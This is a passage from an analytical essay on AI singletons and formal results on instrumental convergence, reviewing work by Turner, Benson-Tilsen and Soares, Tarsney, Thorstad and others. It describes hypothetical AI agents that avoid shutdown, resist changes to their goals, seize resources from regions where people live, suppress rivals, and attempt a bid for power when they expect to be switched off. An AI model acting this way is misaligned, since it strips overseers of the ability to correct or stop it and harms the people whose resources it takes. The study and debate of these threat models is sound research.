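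Finnveden agreed with much of this. He suggested repeating the reasoning under many conditions and having many people and AIs review it. He said a singleton could also be "unreasonably conservative", with most of its AIs doing narrow jobs, a few working on engineering, and none doing anything resembling ethics or philosophy, though this seemed to him a bad idea. Dai doubted that anyone could separate engineering from philosophy, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. He also thought the value lost through lock-in mattered more than its feasibility, since few would choose lock-in if the only workable method lost 99 per cent of what the future could be worth.

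Varied copies therefore protect a singleton against shared errors better than identical ones do, but they also have more to disagree about. Bostrom mentions that a superintelligent singleton might deliberately increase its internal diversity, and that a good one might maintain many different societies to guard against stagnation. A singleton that did either would need a way to keep the variety from turning into opposition, and nobody knows how much variety is safe.

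### Distance

A singleton on one planet can send an order anywhere on it in a fraction of a second. The nearest star beyond the sun is about four light years away, so an order and its acknowledgement would take more than eight years. If a colony 50 light years away rebelled, the news would take 50 years to arrive and a fleet would need at least another 50 to get there, giving the rebels at least a century to prepare.

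Forethought thinks a star system may be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever settled it first could hold it indefinitely. This could become an issue soon after an intelligence explosion. Forethought estimates that the sun's total energy output over minutes or hours would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star in the galaxy and to the reachable galaxies beyond it. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industry and a radio telescope to receive further instructions.

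A singleton could forbid the settlement of other star systems, or it could send only AIs that share its goals. The second policy would replace central control with something like a governor in each system, an arrangement that human empires struggled with. If the governors were exact copies, they would start with a common purpose. But each would learn from different surroundings, and if one's goals drifted, its neighbours could not find out quickly or defeat it easily. Such a civilisation might look united for a very long time and still be in anarchy, because nothing could reliably stop a governor that broke the rules. Strong defences would then make the anarchy permanent, because each power would be secure in its own system.

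Bostrom's definition also allows many singletons to exist in the universe at once if they are too far apart for causal contact, meaning that no signal or object from one can ever reach another. Galaxies can be this far apart because the universe is expanding, and light leaving one now may never reach the other. Two such singletons could not threaten each other or make agreements, so there would be no anarchy between them in any practical sense. Star systems a few light years apart, however, can still trade, threaten and attack, although contact between them is slow.

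If a singleton spread far enough, its most distant parts would permanently lose contact with the centre, and it could become several singletons without any revolt. Each could go on ruling its own region with nobody able to challenge it, so hierarchy would remain everywhere even though the single order had ended.

### Threats that no agency could prevent

Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires that it can prevent every threat to itself. Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) objects that perhaps no agency can do this. The post defines an inevitable threat as one that eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, even if the agency can delay it, and a universal threat as one that is inevitable for every possible agency. No agency could cause a universal threat, because an agency able to cause it could also choose not to.

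The candidates come from physics:

- In a heat death, the universe reaches maximum disorder and nothing can process information any longer.
- In a Big Rip, expansion accelerates until it tears everything into particles.
- In a Big Crunch, the universe collapses.
- Some resource that every agency needs might run out earlier.
- If the vacuum of space is only partly stable, a bubble of a lower-energy kind could form and spread at the speed of light, destroying whatever it reached.

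Physicists don't know which of these will happen, but the post is probably right that at least one threat of this kind exists. If so, nothing could meet Bostrom's definition as literally written. The definition makes more sense if "threats" means other actors and "perpetually" means for as long as the universe permits. Heat death would end a singleton without restoring anarchy, because no actors would be left. The possibility of vacuum decay slightly strengthens the case for spreading out, since a bubble that started far enough away would never arrive.

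Hanson's last objection is that contact with aliens would bring back anarchy. He expects a civilisation from Earth to meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. His figure comes from a theoretical model, because nobody has observed any aliens. If the model is right, even a singleton that had survived its own errors, subordinates and colonies would become one power among several, with nobody above them.

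## Formal results on whether an agent without rivals still seeks power

A singleton that never met a rival might still go on gathering power, because power has uses besides defeating others. AI risk researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the claim that some means, such as survival and resources, help with almost any final goal (one pursued for its own sake), so an AI would tend to seek them whatever its final goal was. Since 2016 several researchers have tried to prove versions of this claim. Their main proofs concern a single agent with no opponent, so they bear directly on whether an AI would keep seeking power after its last rival had gone.

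### Three kinds of power

An agent has power over others if it can get its way when they resist. It has capacity if it has the energy, matter and knowledge to do what it wants. It has security if it is unlikely to lose what it has.

An agent without rivals has no more power over others to gain, because nobody is left to overcome. It may still lack the energy for its projects, and an accident, a revolt or a faulty copy could still bring it down. Capacity and security would therefore remain useful to it, even without the fear of other states that realists stress.

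Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives an example in which one person's power doesn't reduce anyone else's. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept whatever toppings another proposed. Any one of them can bring about any outcome, so they all have complete power at the same time. When people want different things and won't give way, one of them can be sure of getting his choice only if the others can't block it. Disagreement therefore makes people compete for power, but an agent without rivals can still want more of it.

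### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and follows the best possible plan. It may value later rewards less than earlier ones, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step it has to wait. The power of a state s is

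POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V is the total reward the agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over all the rewards the agent might care about. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent gets without doing anything, and multiplying by the fraction turns the total into an average per step.

In the main example, one state stands for shutdown, which the agent can never leave. There is also a room with two states, and the agent can stay in either. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The power of the shutdown state is 1/2, the average of one such number. The power of the room is 2/3, the average of the larger of two, because the agent can settle in whichever state it prefers. So even with no opponent, the agent has more power in the room than when it is shut down.

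The same arithmetic gives 3/4 for three states, 10/11 for ten and 100/101 for a hundred. Going from one state to two adds about 0.17, while going from 100 to 101 adds about 0.0001. An agent like this loses a lot by being switched off but gains almost nothing from one more option when it already has a hundred. This suggests that a singleton, which would have very many options, would have a strong interest in security but little interest in growth. But the result depends on rewards having a ceiling, here 1, and some goals have no ceiling.

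Turner and colleagues also prove that the action with more options tends to be the best one, in the following sense. Any assignment of rewards to states can be shuffled so that the same rewards go to different states. If one action leads to a copy of everything another action leads to, plus more, then at least as many of the shuffled versions favour it as favour the other. Most versions therefore make it best to avoid shutdown, at least for an agent that cares about its long-run average reward. If such an agent could end up in any of 1,000 states and its rewards were independent random numbers, shutdown would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the best state. In Pac-Man, most possible rewards make it best not to die at once, even rewards unrelated to the game's normal score.

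The proofs assume an agent that plans perfectly, which no real system does. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends them to many other ways of making decisions and shows that the more power is at stake, the larger the share of possible settings that lead a system to seek it. Neither work establishes what happens to bystanders. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would gather resources to the detriment of others, but say they do not yet understand when such agents would disempower anyone.

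### Taking resources from places the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model an agent whose situation is closer to a singleton's. It acts in a universe made up of regions, cares about the final state of some of them, and has no competitor. Taking resources from a region may use up some resources at first, as building solar panels does, but yield more later. If a region offers such a net gain, and the gain would let the agent do better elsewhere, then every best plan takes resources from that region, even if the agent doesn't care what happens there.

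In a toy version, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which leaves a useless X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose there are two regions of four bits, and the agent cares only about region A.

| | Region A | Region B | 1s in region A |
|---|---|---|---|
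| Start | 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 1 1 | 1 |
| Best result using A alone | X 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 1 | 2 |
| Best result using both | 1 1 1 1 | X X X 1 | 4 |

The agent burns three of region B's bits, though it isn't hostile to region B. It would still burn three bits there even if it cared a little about B, valuing a 1 there a quarter as much as a 1 in region A, because burning each bit lets it gain more value elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest thinking of B as the region where people live.

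The fourth bit in region B survives because region A has only three 0s to repair, so the agent fully meets its goal without using that bit. If the regions the agent cared about had contained many more 0s, it would have burned all of B or all but one bit. An agent whose goal had no upper limit would never leave anything over.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful AI would not leave the Earth alone merely because space holds far more energy and matter, as some writers have claimed it would. It would do so only if taking the Earth's resources used more than it gained, and every square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. Others expect such an AI to trade with people, but in the model it does so only while trade brings in more than taking the resources would. When several powers exist, an actor that seizes what it wants may meet resistance or lose its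 trading partners. A singleton could seize things with little effort, so it would trade with people only if what they produced was worth more to it than the land and energy they used.

The model is of little use for studying security, because the agent stands outside the universe it acts on and nothing there can damage it unless a researcher adds a special rule. The agent also knows exactly what its actions will do. The result is therefore good evidence that capacity stays useful without rivals, but only for an agent that cares about some regions, is indifferent or nearly indifferent to the others, and would use the resources it took.

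### Positions that nobody can rank

Both models make specific assumptions about the agent's surroundings. Tarsney wants a more general result, so he assumes only that an agent faces a series of choices and chance events that lead to one of several outcomes. He calls a set of probabilities for those outcomes a lottery, and he counts an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

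He then imagines an agent whose goals are random, meaning that nobody knows anything about them in advance. It is as likely to favour one outcome as another, no goal is impossible, and it is not indifferent between all outcomes. He calls a ranking of positions weakly convergent if such an agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher position, and absolutely convergent if it is virtually certain to.

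If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, the ranking is strictly convergent. If its range of lotteries extends beyond the other's in every direction, convergence is absolute. Money or energy might widen an agent's range in roughly this way, because they help with nearly any project. An agent would then also accept some risk to reach the stronger position. If the weaker position is worth 0.5 to it and the stronger one 0.6, it would accept up to a one-in-six chance of ending with nothing.

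Survival fits this pattern, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get nearly the same one by doing nothing. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. Neither argument involves a rival. Tarsney admits that both are idealised, because almost every real choice closes off some possibilities while opening others.

In those cases it may be impossible to tell which position has more power. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions is even weakly convergent if nothing more is known about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the other three with a sixth each. The table gives the agent's chance of an outcome it considers good.

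| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can raise one outcome to a half |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are good | 100% | 83% |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good | 33% | 50% |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection against the one thing that could go wrong, while the hard-to-please agent wants the means to bring about the one thing it values. They would choose different positions, so no measure of power can predict both choices without information about their goals. This seriously limits forecasts about AI, because most real choices involve trade-offs of this kind.

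### Close to absolute power

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence supports firmer predictions about an agent that has a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose the outcome it likes best, so no agent would prefer a different position. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. In a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power and pursuing power requires sacrifices, he expects instrumental convergence to be much less useful for predicting what an agent will do.

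This partly reverses the realist view that states pursue power because they have rivals. On Tarsney's account, the prospect of having no effective rivals makes the pursuit of power easier to predict.

An agent has less reason to seek absolute power if it expects to do well without it. Suppose an agent scores its future from 0 to 1, with 1 if it wins absolute power and 0 if it tries and fails. If it expects 0.4 without trying, it will try whenever its chance of success is above 40 per cent. If its goals are modest and it expects 0.99 without trying, it will try only if its chance is above 99 per cent. Modest goals are therefore a safeguard against a bid for power, so long as the agent expects to be allowed to pursue them. An agent that expected people to switch it off might put its prospects close to zero and try even with a much lower chance of success.

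An agent that already had near-absolute power could gain almost no more power as these measures define it, so the results would mostly give it a reason to keep its position.

### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that power may help agents with many different goals, but the leading arguments don't show that agents will pursue it, let alone so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The case for catastrophe needs that stronger claim. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

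He also objects to counting options, by adding Dreamland to the example in Turner and colleagues' paper. An agent can move freely around Dreamland but never leave it, and in each state there it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If there were 1,000 states outside and 9,000 in Dreamland, an agent with random rewards would want to end up in Dreamland nine times out of ten. If real agents would behave like this, engineers could make them safe by building a Dreamland. If they would instead treat its similar states as one, then counting states is a poor way to predict whether they would avoid shutdown.

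This is a strong objection to the counting, but it doesn't affect the simpler reason to avoid shutdown. An agent that wants real paperclips gets none while it is switched off or counting sheep, so it has reason to avoid both.

Thorstad also objects that real agents do not get their goals by shuffling. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Shuffling could swap those values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a robber. AI systems' goals aren't shuffled either, since developers train them on large amounts of material about right and wrong. As an illustration, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right moral reasons. That answer is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power, but his general point is sound. The theorems describe agents whose goals are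 unknown, and training makes some goals far more likely than others.

The objection is weaker for an AI that already rules the world, because the way it rose to power would be evidence about its goals. Seizing control by force would show that scruples did not stop it, but receiving authority through a treaty would not, so Thorstad's doubts would still apply in full to an AI that gained power that way.

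Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) also starts from random desires and finds narrower tendencies. Agents lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their present desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering people might close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Gallow does not count seeking power in general as a convergent goal.

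The tendencies that survive his criticism mostly concern security. A singleton with them would protect itself and its aims but would have no general reason to expand. Even so, if it disliked leaving things to chance, it might restrict people's freedom simply because free people are hard to predict.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, dispute that rational agents must preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal is not failing to serve a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This argument may not cover an agent that learns today that somebody plans to change its goals next month. That agent still has its goals and can see that the change would defeat them, so it seems to have a reason to prevent it. A singleton might therefore let its goals drift through its own reflection and still stop its subjects from altering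 them.

### Wanting power for itself

All these arguments treat power as a means. An agent that wanted power as an end would keep seeking it whether or not it met its other goals. Thorstad describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. In another experiment from that year, an agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then chopped so fast in new surroundings that it destroyed the forest.

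Both agents gathered more than their tasks needed, but neither shows instrumental convergence. The extra keys didn't help to open anything, and the agent collected them because it had come to treat a useful means as the goal. Thorstad says that no known example comes close to the kind of error that would lead an AI to disempower humanity, and that many of the examples depend on very simple systems.

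Turner's 2022 work includes an invented scenario in which developers train agents among other agents, and the agents learn to value staying alive, gaining resources and forming coalitions because those habits brought success in training. An agent that came to rule without rivals would keep these habits, much as the key collector went on collecting keys it did not need. Its conduct would then be explained by how its goals had formed, rather than by fear of rivals or the usefulness of the habits.

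### Goals with and without a limit

An agent that seeks power only as a means will want as much as helps it achieve its goal. If the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, every extra tonne of metal helps. An agent with an unbounded goal like this has reason to keep expanding as long as there is anything left to take.

A satiable goal is one that limited resources can fully or almost fully meet, such as keeping one garden in bloom. Once the agent has enough water, soil and labour, a second planet would add nothing to the garden. But a fire could still destroy it, so protection remains valuable after growth stops being useful.

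Some satiable goals can be completed. An agent that wants to prove a theorem needs neither growth nor protection once it has the proof, but until then it might want a great deal of both. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined an AI that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Such an agent needs only one proof, but if it wants the highest possible chance of finding it, it can always use more computers.

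Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that an agent could be made safe by having it accept any plan that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing in 1956. Such an agent might accept a plan to build a second, much more ambitious agent to do the job, and nothing would then restrain the second agent.

Turner tried to limit the pursuit of power directly. His method rewards an agent for its task and penalises it for gaining or losing the ability to do a range of other tasks. In small grid worlds and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, the method made agents more cautious and kept more options open. An agent successfully trained this way would have a reason not to expand even if its task favoured expansion. However, the agents in these tests were far less capable than one that could rule others.

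### What protection is worth

Suppose a singleton has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything. The average time until that happens is 1 divided by the yearly chance, or 100 years. Halving the chance raises the average to 200 years. This is true whether the danger is a rival, an asteroid or a fault in the singleton's own software, so protection is still useful after all rivals are gone.

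An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, makes a million a year and has a 1% chance of losing control each year can expect to make 100 million before it loses control. It can raise this to 200 million by doubling production or halving the risk, and to 400 million by doing both. An agent that wants only one garden gains nothing from doubling production, but halving the risk lets it keep the garden for another 100 years on average.

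The gain is much smaller for an impatient agent. The table's last column gives the garden's total value if the agent counts each year as worth 5 per cent less than the one before. Even a garden that lasted for ever would then be worth only 20.

| Yearly chance of loss | Average time until loss | Chance of lasting a century | Total value to an impatient agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 16.8 |
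| 0.5% | 200 years | 61% | 18.3 |
| 0.25% | 400 years | 78% | 19.1 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% | 20.0 |

The patient agent gains more years from each halving than from the one before, while the impatient agent gains less each time and would soon stop adding protection.

Protection also takes resources, so an agent with a satiable goal may still keep growing. Suppose the garden's owner can halve the risk by doubling its guards. A patient owner that wants the garden to last as long as possible will keep doubling them until it runs out of materials. An owner content with a 99 per cent chance of the garden lasting a century will stop at about 100 times the original number. A satiable goal therefore reliably limits growth only if the agent also accepts less than complete certainty.

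Dangers that no agent can reduce set another limit. If physical events that nobody could prevent made up 0.01 percentage points of the yearly risk, no number of guards could raise the average above 10,000 years. A hundredfold increase in guards would bring it to 5,000 years, and a further tenfold increase to about 9,100. Beyond that point, even a very patient agent would gain little from more guards.

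### Preventing rivals and settling space

A future rival able to block some of a singleton's plans would narrow the range of lotteries the singleton could choose from. If an agent of the kind Tarsney describes could prevent such a rival without giving anything up, it would have no reason to allow one and would usually have some reason to prevent it. In practice, the necessary surveillance takes resources, and the singleton may also lose whatever the people it stops would have produced.

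A singleton with an unbounded goal has a strong reason to suppress rivals despite the drawbacks, since they would use matter and energy it wants for itself. A garden keeper needs to stop only rivals that might harm the garden, so it could leave the others alone if it could tell which were harmless. If it couldn't, it might suppress them all for safety, and its subjects would notice little difference from rule by an agent with an unbounded goal.

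Benson-Tilsen and Soares count space travel among the convergent goals, because an agent that reaches more regions can improve them by its own standards or use what they contain. Their model leaves out the possibility that a distant region becomes a rival. For a rough estimate of how much this matters, suppose that accidents have a 1 per cent chance a year of destroying each site, that surviving sites rebuild a lost one within the year, and that each site after the first has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of rebelling and destroying all the others.

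| Number of sites | Average time until the singleton loses everything | Expected output, counting one site for one year as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 100 |
| 2 | About 910 years | About 1,820 |
| 3 | About 500 years | About 1,500 |
| 4 | About 330 years | About 1,330 |

A second site protects well against accidents, because one accident rarely destroys both. A third adds more danger from rebellion than it removes from accidents, so with these numbers both the garden keeper and the paperclip maker would stop at two. If the yearly chance of rebellion were 1 per cent, the garden keeper would do slightly better with a single site, but the paperclip maker would still build a second. At 2 per cent, both would keep to one site.

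Expansion without end therefore requires an unbounded goal and distant sites that are either loyal or too weak to harm the centre. Forethought thinks a star system may be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, a rebel colony could keep its own system but not destroy the others, and the paperclip maker would gain from every new colony that stayed loyal for a while. It would also have a reason to settle the best systems quickly, before anyone else did.
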